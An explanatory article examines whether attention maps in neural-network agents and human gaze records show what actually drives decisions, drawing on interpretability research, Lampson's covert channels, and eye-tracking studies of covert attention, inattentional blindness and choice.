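# Does an agent's visible attention show what drives its decisions?

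## What visible attention is asked to show

Visible attention is any record an observer can inspect of what an agent is selecting from its input. For a person, the record is usually gaze, which an eye-tracker logs as points on a screen. For an artificial neural network, a program that learns a task by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, it is often an attention map. This is a heat map laid over the input, with bright areas marking the parts the network weighted most. People read gaze and attention maps as explanations. If a driver glances at the mirror and then changes lanes, for example, they presume that what the driver saw there influenced the decision.

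Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained agents with attention maps to play Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the bright areas of the map run along the corridors ahead of the player's character, and when a ghost appears in one corridor, the agent takes another. A viewer of the replay will conclude that the agent turned because of the ghost.

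### Three claims in one explanation

That conclusion contains three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two hold. *Use* means that what the agent visibly attends to affects its decision. *Exclusivity* means that nothing else affects the decision. *Order* means that the looking comes before the decision and helps form it.

An agent might memorise the game, so that each completed look triggers the next move in a fixed sequence, whatever is on the screen. Order would hold because the look comes before the move, and exclusivity would hold because nothing elsewhere on the screen affects the move. But the agent would not be using what it looks at, since it would still turn if the ghost were replaced with an empty corridor.

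Suppose the agent turns away from the ghost only if it has not just scored. It looks at the ghost before turning, and the ghost affects the decision, but exclusivity is false because the decision also depends on whether the agent just scored. This case is plausible in Mott and colleagues' network, because the agent's previous action and previous reward go directly to the decision-making part and never appear on the map.

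Order can fail on its own if the agent detects the ghost early, decides to turn, and only then directs its attention map to the ghost. Removing the ghost at the start would then prevent the turn, but removing it between the decision and the recorded look would not. The design allows this failure too. The signal that steers the map comes from the agent's memory of the previous step, so a decision to turn that is already in memory could direct the map to the ghost.

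Researchers rarely separate these claims. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collects 46 interpretations of game-playing agents from 11 papers, all based on saliency maps, a family of heat maps that includes attention maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the interpretations came with a further experiment. In one of those experiments, researchers placed an extra pellet beside a path that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its trained moves, much like the memorising agent above. None of the nine interpretations based on attention maps, including the corridor-scanning one, had such support.

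Atrey and colleagues also tested a plausible interpretation of their own. In Amidar, a maze game, enemies looked brighter on the agent's maps when they were near the player. Over 1,000 frames, however, brightness had little or no relation to distance, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away barely changed their brightness. Their agent had no attention stage, and they computed its maps by other methods, so the result counts more against how observers draw conclusions from maps than against attention maps themselves.

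### Attention as a weighted average

Most attention stages today follow the scheme that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The network turns each location of the input (a patch of an image, or a token, meaning a word or part of one) into two lists of numbers. The *key* serves for matching and the *value* holds the content that travels onward. A third list, the *query*, represents what the network is searching for at that moment. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, which is high where the two align. A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

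αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

z = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at location i, αᵢ is that location's attention weight, and d is the length of the query. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the query and keys, because larger scores would make training harder. If three locations have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so even the dark areas of a map contribute a little.

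An attention map shows the weights αᵢ. A weight of 0.67 is one value's share in an average, and it doesn't show what that value contains or what later stages do with the average. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models only as a possible side benefit.

The version above is *soft* selection, which blends the values from all locations. In *hard* selection, the network picks one or a few locations and passes on only their values. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes an image-captioning system tried with both methods. There, αᵢ is location i's share of the blend in the soft version and the probability of picking location i in the hard version. Soft selection is easier to train because every step is smooth, but hard selection gives a cleaner record because it lists the chosen locations and excludes the values from all others.

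### Ways past the attention stage

The case for reading an attention map as a full account of a decision rests on attention being a *bottleneck*, a narrow stage that all information must pass through to reach the decision. Mott and colleagues designed their agent around a bottleneck that reduces a grid of 540 locations to four averaged vectors at each step. A *bypass path* is a route to the decision that avoids the attention stage, and it can be easy to miss. Xu and colleagues offered their maps as a view of what the model "sees", but the starting state of their captioning network is also set by the plain average of all the image features. The network therefore has a summary of the whole image before the first map exists.

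One standard bypass is the *residual connection*, which adds a layer's input, unchanged, to its output, so if the layer computes F(x), the next layer receives F(x) + x. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced this form in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to make very deep networks trainable, and stressed that their shortcuts "are never closed". Transformers have a residual connection around every attention stage, so the information already at a location continues past that stage whatever the attention weights are.

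An attention map can also mislead about what a location contains. A unit's *receptive field* is the part of the input that can influence it. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), each unit draws on a two-by-two square of the layer below, so after two layers a unit depends on nine inputs. With the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues give, neighbouring cells of the attention map lie 8 pixels apart, but each cell draws on a square 20 pixels wide after the first two layers, and a recurrent layer widens that further with every time step. A bright cell beside a ghost may therefore contain information about the ghost. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that pixels near the centre of the field have far more influence than those at its edge.

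The same problem arises in people, who can shift their attention by moving their eyes (*overt attention*) or while keeping them still (*covert attention*). *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* (MacInnes, Jóhannesson and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Hermann von Helmholtz kept his eyes on a pinhole of light in a dark room, directed his attention elsewhere, and could read the letters there when a flash lit them. The two kinds of attention usually move together, but an eye-tracker records only the overt kind.

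### Where the term "covert channel" comes from

The "covert" in *covert channel* has a different origin, in computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program can vary how much it computes, reads and writes, and a second program on the same machine can detect the pattern from the machine's performance. Lampson called such routes, which were not meant to transfer information, covert channels. He distinguished them from legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which the owner must receive but whose amount can also leak a few bits.

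Lampson had in mind a program written to leak information, whereas a network that learns to win a game has nobody to signal to. His way of defining a channel still applies, because it depends on what can influence what, whatever the designer intended. For visible attention, a covert channel is any route by which information reaches a decision without appearing in the record the observer inspects. This definition is broader than Lampson's because it also includes the bill in his example. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes timing channels as conveying information by when something happens rather than what happens. A choice of location can similarly convey information by where something happens.

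Lampson added two warnings that apply here. An effect of any size above zero can carry information reliably, if slowly. A defender also has to find every channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method for doing so exists in a system of even moderate complexity. So while one good experiment can establish use by showing that the ghost matters, exclusivity is much harder to establish because no single experiment can rule out everything else.

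### Exclusivity in symbols

Let X be the whole input, S the locations the agent chose, V the content shown there, and A the action. Assume that the input fixes the choice of locations. Take an input x for which the agent chose locations s and found content v. Exclusivity requires that

P(A | X = x) = P(A | S = s, V = v) = P(A | x has v at s)

The left-hand term predicts the action from the whole input. The middle term predicts it from the record, which is that the agent chose s and found v. The right-hand term predicts it from the content alone, so it covers every input with v at s, including those where the agent looked elsewhere.

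If the left equality fails, A depends on X even when S and V are held fixed, so there is a bypass. Changing the scene outside s then changes the action, even though the chosen locations and their content stay the same.

If the right equality breaks, A depends on S beyond what V alone supports. This is *encoding in the selection*. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines it for methods that explain a predicted label by selecting a few inputs, and the definition works equally well for an action. In the paper's example, a selector with access to all of a patient's data displays the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither has any bearing on pneumonia, but anyone who knows this rule can make the diagnosis from which one appears, without seeing the symptoms and lab results behind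 the choice.

Neither equality includes time, so both can hold even when the order condition fails. Both also hold for the agent that has memorised its moves, even though it fails the use condition.

*Mutual information* measures how strong such dependence is. It is written I(X;A) and is the average drop in uncertainty about X, in bits, from learning A. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. If a ghost is equally likely to come from any of four directions, learning its direction gives two bits, the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The conditional form I(A;X | S,V) measures how much information the action shares with the input once the record is known, and a value above zero means there is a bypass. Puli and colleagues measure encoding in a similar way, by how much the fact that the selector chose s adds once the content at s is known. *Shannon information and integrated information*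 (2024) points out that mutual information gives the number of bits that get through but doesn't identify them or what they mean.

The mathematical argument for a bottleneck is the *data-processing inequality*. If an input X affects A only through an intermediate stage Z, then the mutual information satisfies I(X;A) ≤ I(X;Z). Later processing can lose information about X but cannot restore what Z left out. This follows because Z and A together contain I(X;Z) + I(X;A | Z) of information about X, and A alone cannot contain more than that. The second term is zero because X affects A only through Z.

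This limit applies only if all the information that reaches the agent's actions passes through Z. If there is also a bypass B, the limit becomes what Z and B jointly carry, which can be far more than Z carries alone. For example, if the attention stage lets through one bit about the ghost's direction but the agent still dodges correctly from all four sides, its actions share two bits with the input, so at least one bit came by another route. However, an agent that stays under the limit may still be getting its information through the bypass.

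Even with a perfect bottleneck, the selection can encode information about the rest of the input. A hard attention stage passes on both the selected location S and the content V found there, so the action can carry at most I(X;S,V) bits of information about the input X. The location alone can carry more than enough information to identify the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a selector to reveal a single pixel of a handwritten digit to a second network, which then named the digit with 96% accuracy. Each image has 784 pixels, so the choice of one can carry up to 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes 3.3.

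## Where people look and what they take in

People see fine detail only at the fovea, a small area near the centre of the retina, so they have to point their eyes at whatever they want to examine. MacInnes and colleagues note that people searching a scene move their eyes about three times a second. Each jump of the eyes is a *saccade* and each pause is a *fixation*. An eye-tracker's record is largely a list of fixations, with the position and duration of each.

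In 1980, the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed the *eye-mind assumption*, that a reader's eyes stay on a word for as long as the reader is processing it, and that the reader processes only that word in the meantime. They paired it with the *immediacy assumption*, that readers interpret each word on reaching it instead of waiting for the rest of the sentence. If both assumptions hold, someone who reads "The old train the young" settles on a meaning for "train" before reaching "the young", and the time spent looking at each word measures the work it required.

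If this theory were right, use, exclusivity and order would all hold for a reader's gaze, at least within the text. The theory had some success. Just and Carpenter accounted for 72% of the variation in how long people looked at each word, using properties such as its number of syllables, how common it was and whether it ended a sentence. In *Real Reading Behavior* (1980), Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter then set out to build computer models of comprehension that had to fit the fixation data.

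The strict form of the assumption fails even for reading. Readers skip many short, predictable words and understand them anyway, and they start processing the next word before they look at it. *Eye movements in reading* (Radach and Kennedy, 2013) is a review that focuses partly on this spread of processing over several words. The 72% is also hard to interpret, because long words tend to be rare and often take two fixations just to see in full. Most of the variation in looking time came from the number of fixations on a word, and much less from how long each one lasted. A weaker version of the assumption, that people mostly process what they look at, still underlies most eye-tracking research, including work on how people choose between options.

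### Attention arrives before the eyes

The weaker version has good experimental support. Hoffman and Subramaniam (1995) asked people to move their eyes to one location and to detect a letter that flashed just before the eyes moved. People detected the letter best when it appeared where their eyes were about to land, even when the experimenters told them to attend somewhere else.

Deubel and Schneider (1996), in *Saccade Target Selection and Object Recognition*, measured how precisely attention is tied to the target of the next eye movement. Participants prepared to look at one item in a row of characters. Before their eyes moved, one of the items briefly turned into an E or its mirror image and then vanished, and participants had to say which it was. They did well if the letter appeared at the item they were about to look at, but little better than guessing if it was one degree of visual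 angle away, about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

When a person's eyes move to something, their attention has almost certainly moved there already, so they begin to take in an object slightly before the eye-tracker logs a look at it. The delay is short, since a saccade takes roughly a fifth of a second to prepare, and it matters only when an observer wants to know whether a look came before a fast decision. A bigger difficulty is that these experiments show only that people cannot easily move their eyes without moving their attention. They leave open whether attention can also shift while the eyes stay still.

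### Attention without gaze

Helmholtz's dark-room observation, in which he read letters away from the point he was staring at, suggested that they can. Michael Posner turned it into a measurement with a task that he described in 1980:

1. The participant looks at the centre of a screen and keeps looking there.
2. A cue appears at the centre. It is either an arrow pointing left or right, or a plus sign, which gives no information.
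3. After a short delay, a target lights up on the left or the right. When the cue was an arrow, the target appears on the side it pointed to in 80% of trials.
4. The participant presses a key as soon as the target appears. The key is the same for both sides.
5. The experimenter monitors the eyes and discards trials in which they moved.

People respond faster when the arrow points the right way than they do after a plus sign, and more slowly when it points the wrong way. There is only one key, so they can't have gained time by preparing the correct hand. They also didn't get a sharper view, because their eyes stayed in the centre. A gaze record alone would show the same central dot in every trial.

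The speed-up could still mean that people demanded less evidence before responding on the side where they expected the target. Heyman, Montemayor and Grisanzio (2017), in *Dissociating Attention and Eye Movements in a Quantitative Analysis of Attention Allocation*, avoided this problem by using a task that required reading. A screen showed two rows of three digits, one above the other, for about 160 milliseconds. The next screen listed seven numbers, and participants had to pick the one that was the sum of one of the rows. The experimenters set the display time so people could add up one row but not both. Anyone who attended to the wrong row had to guess, with a one-in-seven chance of being right.

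When the rows were 15 degrees apart, gaze predicted which row people could add. People looking near the top row got its sums right and the bottom row's sums mostly wrong, and vice versa. When the gap was only 0.32 degrees, people looking at the same area of the screen gave correct answers for the top row on some trials and for the bottom row on others. They could still add only one row at a time, so their attention must have switched between rows while their gaze stayed in the same area.

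The experiment had only eight people for each gap. Across areas of the screen, the rank correlation between success with the top row and success with the bottom row was −0.94 for the wide gap and 0.80 for the narrow one. The second correlation was not statistically significant because there were so few areas to compare.

Heyman and colleagues also worked out how people divided their attention, using only their right and wrong answers. Let p be the share of trials on which a person attends to the top row, and g the chance that a guess is correct. Leaving out slips in arithmetic, the proportions of correct answers when the matching sum belongs to the top row and to the bottom row are

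C(top) = p + (1 − p)g

C(bottom) = (1 − p) + pg

These add up to 1 + g, which gives g. Substituting it back gives

p = (1 − C(bottom)) / (2 − C(top) − C(bottom))

Someone who is right 80% of the time for the top row and 34% for the bottom row has a g of 0.14 and a p of about 0.77, so they attended to the top row on roughly three trials in four. In the experiment the median g was 0.16, close to the one in seven expected from guessing, which suggests people took in almost nothing from the row they ignored. The method measures covert attention, which an eye-tracker misses, but it needs many trials and a task designed for the purpose. It also gives only an average, so it cannot show where attention was on any one trial.

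In the same data, accuracy stayed at about 80% when people looked anywhere from roughly 1 to 5 degrees from the digits they needed. A dot on a gaze plot therefore marks the middle of a much larger area that a person can take in with one fixation, much as a cell of an attention map draws on pixels outside its own square.

People do not always benefit from separating attention and gaze. MacInnes and colleagues covered a search display with a grey mask and let people see part of it through a round window that followed either their gaze or a computer mouse. With the mouse, people could uncover one place while looking at another, and to some extent they did. They also took about a third of a second longer to answer, perhaps partly because a mouse is slower to steer than the eyes. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people were faster with the mouse when spotting a change between two pictures.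 The gap between attention and gaze therefore probably depends on the task, and an observer cannot assume the same error in every task.

### Whether tiny eye movements reveal covert attention

Even when people stare at a dot, their eyes make *microsaccades*, tiny jumps that are usually smaller than one degree. In most experiments, a gaze with these jumps still counts as steady fixation, and Heyman and colleagues sorted gaze into areas too large to reveal them. If every shift of attention came with a microsaccade, a good enough eye-tracker could follow attention after all.

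*All eyes on attention* (Benedetto and Poletti, 2022) describes the premotor theory of attention, which holds that people shift attention to a place by preparing to move their eyes there, whether or not they then move them. In 2018, Lowet and colleagues reported evidence for a tight link between attention and eye movements. They recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and found that the neurons responded more strongly to an attended object only after a microsaccade (a tiny eye movement) towards it.

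Yu, Herman and colleagues (2022), in *Microsaccades as a marker not a cause for attention-related modulation*, tested the link in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements and attention. They trained two macaques on a version of the cueing task. Each monkey stared at a central dot while a cue marked one side of the screen. A coloured patch then appeared on each side. The monkey had to release a joystick if the patch on the cued side changed colour, and hold on if the other patch changed. The monkeys caught more than 80% of the changes on the cued side and rarely responded to changes on the other side, so they were attending to the correct patch.

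Neurons in the superior colliculus fired more when the cued patch was in the part of the visual field they respond to. This difference was larger on trials where the monkey caught the change than on trials where it missed, so it has some bearing on the decision. The difference also appeared during periods with no microsaccades. When a microsaccade towards the cued side did occur, the difference was already there before the eyes moved, so the microsaccade cannot have caused it. An observer would also have learned little from the microsaccades, because while the monkeys waited for a change, they made about as many away from the cued side as towards it.

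In *Functional but not obligatory link between microsaccades and neural modulation*, Liu, Nobre and van Ede (2022) found a similar pattern in 23 people. Participants memorised two tilted bars, one on each side of the screen. The bars disappeared, and a colour change at the centre of the screen then indicated which one to reproduce. When people attend to one side, a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second weakens on the opposite side of the head. Liu and colleagues measured this weakening with electrodes on the scalp and found it equally strong whether participants made a microsaccade towards where the indicated bar had been or made none.

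Their figures can be used to estimate how much a very precise eye-tracker could reveal. Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the cue, the first microsaccade went towards the bar's remembered position in 44% of trials and away from it in 22%, and there was no microsaccade in the other 34%. An observer who guessed the side from the direction of the microsaccade, and guessed at random when there was none, would be right 61% of the time. If left and right are equally likely, knowing the side takes one bit of information, and the direction of the first microsaccade provides about 0.05 bits.

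Liu, Alexopoulou and van Ede (2024), in *Attentional shifts bias microsaccade direction but do not cause new microsaccades*, help explain why the signal is so weak. They compared cues whose colour matched one of two remembered bars with cues whose colour matched neither and so gave people no reason to shift attention. After a matching cue, more microsaccades went towards the relevant bar, but the total number did not rise. The data were about 12 times more likely if there was no increase than if there was one. Attention seems to bias the direction of microsaccades that would have happened anyway, so a shift of attention doesn't show up in microsaccades unless one was already due.

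Both human experiments used remembered objects, which Liu and colleagues chose because the bias is especially strong for them. The signal may be weaker, or even reversed, when the objects are still on the screen. When something flashes at the edge of vision and draws attention automatically, people's microsaccades tend to move away from it.

### Looking without taking in

Gaze can also mislead in the opposite way, when people look at something and take in little or nothing. Most readers have reached the bottom of a page and realised they remember none of it. Erik Reichle and colleagues (2010) studied this by tracking the eyes of four people as they read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. The readers pressed a key whenever they noticed their mind had wandered, and the experimenters occasionally interrupted to ask whether it had.

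Attentive readers look longer at rare words than at common ones. Just before readers in Reichle's study noticed that their minds had wandered, their fixations became longer overall, and the length of each fixation depended less on how common the word was. Their eyes kept moving along the lines, so a plot of where they looked would still have resembled reading. Fixation times were a better guide to whether they were taking the words in, but the difference shows up only as an average over many words, so it cannot establish whether a reader took in a particular sentence.

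Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) showed that experts working in their own field can look straight at something without noticing it. They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the chest for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. All of them could see the gorilla when the experimenters showed them the scan again.

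*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something plainly visible while attending to something else. In a well-known experiment from 1999, about half the viewers of a basketball video missed a person in a gorilla suit because they were counting passes.

Gaze records would have correctly explained why 8 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla did so, because those eight never looked directly at it. The other 12 did look at it, so their gaze records would have suggested that they had seen the gorilla and decided not to mention it. Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung, but some studies have used unexpected findings that matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) includes these among the five studies of the effect it found in radiology.

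Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reports that 60 to 80% of radiologists' errors in ordinary practice are failures to spot an abnormality that others can see on the image afterwards. Most of the rest are misinterpretations. Without gaze recordings, nobody can tell how many of the missed abnormalities the radiologists never looked at and how many they looked at without noticing.

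Brady also describes a study in which doctors re-examined old mammograms of women who later turned out to have breast cancer. The doctors found signs of cancer in 41% when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did. Someone who inspects a gaze record usually knows what was on the screen and how things turned out, so they are likely to overestimate what the person could have seen.

### When people say they saw nothing

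The claim that the radiologists failed to see the gorilla is based on what they said when asked. A person might glimpse something and still answer "no" because they weren't sure what it was or didn't want to seem distracted from the task. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five online experiments with more than 25,000 participants, about 19,000 of whom remained after exclusions.

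In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the left or right edge of the display. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked them to say, or guess, which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

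A percentage like this can mislead if people favour one answer, so Nartker and colleagues used signal detection theory. In this theory, a person's internal evidence that a thing is present varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the person answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold, the *criterion*. Two people with equally good eyesight can give different answers because one sets a higher threshold.

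To separate eyesight from threshold, researchers need the hit rate H, which is how often people say "yes" when the thing is there, and the false-alarm rate F, which is how often they say "yes" when it is not. The function z turns each proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is sensitivity. It is zero when people cannot tell presence from absence. The second, c, is response bias, which is positive when people tend to answer "no".

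For the left-or-right question, "left" counts as "yes". Among the people who had denied noticing anything, about 73% of those shown the line on the left answered "left", as did 46% of those shown it on the right. The z values for these rates are 0.60 and −0.11, a difference of 0.71. Because choosing between two places is easier than making a yes-or-no judgement, the standard method divides this difference by √2, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.5. Nartker and colleagues report 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.85). For comparison, a d′ of 2 would mean about 92% correct on the same question.

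Some of the later experiments also asked people who were shown no extra object whether they had noticed one, which gives a false-alarm rate. In the largest experiment, a coloured shape drifted across the screen for five seconds while people counted how often moving squares bounced off the walls. Of those shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those not shown it. That gives a d′ of 2.01 and a c of 0.45, so people leaned towards answering "no". Those who denied noticing the shape could not say which side it had been on, but they could name its colour and form slightly better than chance, with d′ values of 0.12 and 0.23. For someone with no preference between the answers, this is about 52% and 55% correct.

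### What a group result says about one person

Researchers normally calculate d′ from hundreds of trials with the same person. Here each person could contribute only one, because the object is no longer unexpected once they have answered a question about it. Nartker and colleagues therefore pooled everyone's answers as if they came from one "super subject", which assumes that people share a similar threshold and that the evidence is equally variable whether or not the object is there. Neither assumption seems to invalidate the result. The left-or-right question does not depend on a threshold, and when they changed the variability by a quarter in either direction, d′ in the largest experiment stayed between about 1.9 and 2.1.

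More basically, pooling cannot show how sensitivity is spread across people. A reviewer, whose comments appear alongside the paper by Nartker and colleagues, offered a simple reading of the first experiment. Of the 107 people who denied noticing the line, 39 chose the wrong side. About 39 others must have chosen the right side by luck, which leaves 29 who saw the line but didn't say so. On this reading, the rest of the group was blind to the line, and the true rate of blindness was 21% instead of 29%.

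Nartker and colleagues reply that this treats seeing as all or nothing. They argue that many people could have had weak evidence, and that some of them chose the wrong side because of random noise. The pooled result of 63.6% doesn't show which account is right, because it could come from a mix of people who saw the line and people who didn't, or from a group who all saw it faintly.

Confidence ratings might have helped to separate them. In the third experiment, the 204 people who said they were highly confident they had noticed nothing still located the line better than chance as a group, with a d′ of 0.34, or roughly 60% correct. Oddly, the 601 people who were only moderately confident did no better than guessing. The reviewer suspected that some of the 204 had misread the questions, because 18 of them were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of those 18 were right.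 Nartker and colleagues answer that a person can be sure that nothing appeared and also sure that, if something did, it was on the left. The reviewer expected the result to vanish without such people, but leaving out all 18 would lower the group's accuracy only to about 58%, so the result would probably just weaken.

The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had measured how often people see these objects when they are looking for them, so some of the misses in the brief displays may have had little to do with attention. Another reviewer objected that many earlier studies had asked several follow-up questions, and that correct guesses might reflect unconscious processing. Nartker and colleagues accept that the processing could be unconscious and present their claim about awareness as tentative.

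Whether the processing was conscious matters little for judging what influenced a decision. A person who answers "left" has made a decision, and across the group the line affected those decisions. An observer who relied on people's reports would have ruled out the line's influence, so reports, like gaze, can understate what people processed.

There is also evidence that things people don't report seeing can affect their decisions about something else. Moore and Egeth (1997) asked people to compare the lengths of two lines against a background of dots. On some trials the dots formed a pattern that makes one line look longer, and people's judgements shifted accordingly, although most could not describe the pattern afterwards. Later experiments have repeated this result, but a 2022 meta-analysis of processing during inattentional blindness found that the overall effect disappeared after correction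 for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The experiments by Nartker and colleagues are better evidence because they are large and preregistered, but they did not include eye tracking. Drew's team tracked the radiologists' eyes but did not ask those who missed the gorilla to guess which lung it was in, so the 12 who looked straight at it may have taken in more than they reported.

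## Whether gaze shows the reasons for a choice

Someone choosing between two snacks can see both clearly, so they are unlikely to miss one as the radiologists missed the gorilla. What their gaze reveals about the choice is harder to establish. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, introduced the task that much of this research uses. They ran it with 39 students who had not eaten for three hours:

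1. The student rates 70 snacks from −10 to 10, according to how much they would like to eat each one at the end of the session.
2. The student looks at the centre of a screen for two seconds. Two snacks then appear, one on each side. Snacks with negative ratings never appear.
3. The student takes as long as they like and presses the left or right arrow key to choose. An eye-tracker records their gaze throughout.
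4. After 100 choices, the experimenter picks one at random, and the student eats the snack they chose in it.

The students chose the better-rated snack only 78% of the time. After allowing for the ratings, they were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last.

How much the students liked a snack seemed to have little influence on how they looked at it. Their first look went to the better snack only about half the time, and liking a snack more had little effect on how long each look lasted. Habit had more influence on where they looked first, with 74% of first looks going to the left. Students who looked left first more often also chose the snack on the left more often (a correlation of 0.38). This suggests that looking habits unrelated to the snacks can affect what people eat.

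### A model in which looking adds weight

A *drift-diffusion model* treats a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence. The person decides when the tally reaches one of two thresholds. Krajbich and colleagues' version, the *attentional drift-diffusion model*, makes the tally depend on gaze. The tally x starts at 0, and the person chooses the left snack if it reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. It changes every millisecond:

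looking left: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + d(r_left − θ r_right) + εₜ

looking right: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + d(θ r_left − r_right) + εₜ

Here r_left and r_right are the ratings, d sets the speed, and εₜ is random noise. The discount θ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the snack the person is not looking at. The values that best fit the students' choices were d = 0.0002, θ = 0.3, and a noise standard deviation of 0.02.

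Suppose the left snack is rated 4, the right snack is rated 6, the tally is 0.2 and the person is looking left. The next step adds 0.0002 × (4 − 0.3 × 6) = 0.00044. If the noise on that step is −0.01, the tally moves to 0.19044. Noise outweighs the drift on any single step, but the drift builds up. Half a second of looking left adds 0.22 on average, and half a second of looking right subtracts 0.48. The tally therefore tends to move towards whichever snack the person is looking at, even if it is the lower-rated one. Without the discount (θ = 1), the tally would drift towards the right snack by 0.2 every half-second, wherever the person looked.

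In the model, the tally usually reaches the threshold of the snack the person is looking at, which explains why people tend to choose what they looked at last. But if that snack's rating is below 30% of the other's, the tally moves toward the other snack's threshold.

In this model, looking affects the choice, so use holds. Exclusivity does not hold at any given moment, because θ is above zero and the snack not being looked at still affects the drift. If the right snack's rating rose from 6 to 7, the drift during a look at the left snack would fall from 0.00044 to 0.00038 per millisecond. Krajbich and colleagues also tested a version with θ = 0, in which the snack not being looked at has no effect, and it fitted significantly worse. When they fitted each student separately, the average θ was 0.52, so the snack not being looked at kept about half its weight.

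A defender of gaze records could reply that people usually look at both snacks at some point. The influence of the other snack might then come from their memory of an earlier look, which is in the record. Li and Ma (2021), in *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, built a model that works this way. A person starts with a vague estimate of each snack's value and improves it only while looking at that snack. The snack's appeal is

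U = μ − Aσ

where μ is the estimated value, σ is the uncertainty about it, and A is how much the person dislikes uncertainty. Looking at a snack for longer always lowers σ, which makes the snack more attractive. This model fitted the students' choices better than the original attentional model, but worse than a version of it in which the thresholds move closer together over time. Those choices therefore leave it unclear whether people use a snack while they are not looking at it.

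*Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* reports a more direct test. Fifty adults chose between two foods. In one condition, both foods stayed on the screen, and in the other, each food was visible only while the person looked at its location. People could remember what they had already seen in both conditions, but hiding the other food roughly doubled the effect of gaze on choice. When both foods were visible, people were probably also getting information from the edge of their vision about the food they weren't looking at, which an eye-tracker does not record.

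### Changing where people look

Krajbich and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not establish that looking affects choice. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, compare looking to reaching. If people chose items by reaching for them, their hands would be near the chosen item just before the choice, but nobody would conclude that the reaching created the preference. To find out whether looking is different, experimenters have to change what people attend to and see whether their choices change.

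In their first study, Pleskac and colleagues showed 61 people two patches of flickering dots, with the number of dots changing 20 times a second. Half the participants chose a patch to gamble on, and their reward depended on how many dots appeared in it next. The other half judged which patch had more dots on average. Just before the patches appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds at the centre of the screen or to one side. Participants knew the red dot had no bearing on the right answer, but a sudden flash draws attention anyway.

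The flash affected choices more in the gambling group than in the judging group, although both saw the same displays. If attention had only made one patch look fuller, the two groups should have responded alike. Pleskac and colleagues therefore concluded that attention also raises the value people place on an option. In a second study, they showed the patches one at a time and varied how long each stayed on the screen. The effect was again larger for gambles.

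Another method is to wait until a person is looking at a particular option and then ask them to choose. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues used it for moral questions in 2015, and Le Pelley and Newell used it with 217 people choosing between gambles in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* (2026). In each trial, people chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. The computer secretly made one option the target. Once a person had looked at the target for 750 milliseconds and at the other option for 250 milliseconds, both options vanished and a message told them to choose. After each choice, the computer made the chosen option slightly worse and the other slightly better, until the person had no clear preference.

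People treated a guaranteed 100 points as equal to a 50% chance of 283 points when the safe option was the target, but as equal to a 50% chance of 266 when the risky option was the target. They almost always looked at the target last but did not look at it for longer overall, so the last look seems to have an effect of its own, though a small one. In other trials, where one option was clearly better, people chose it at least 95% of the time.

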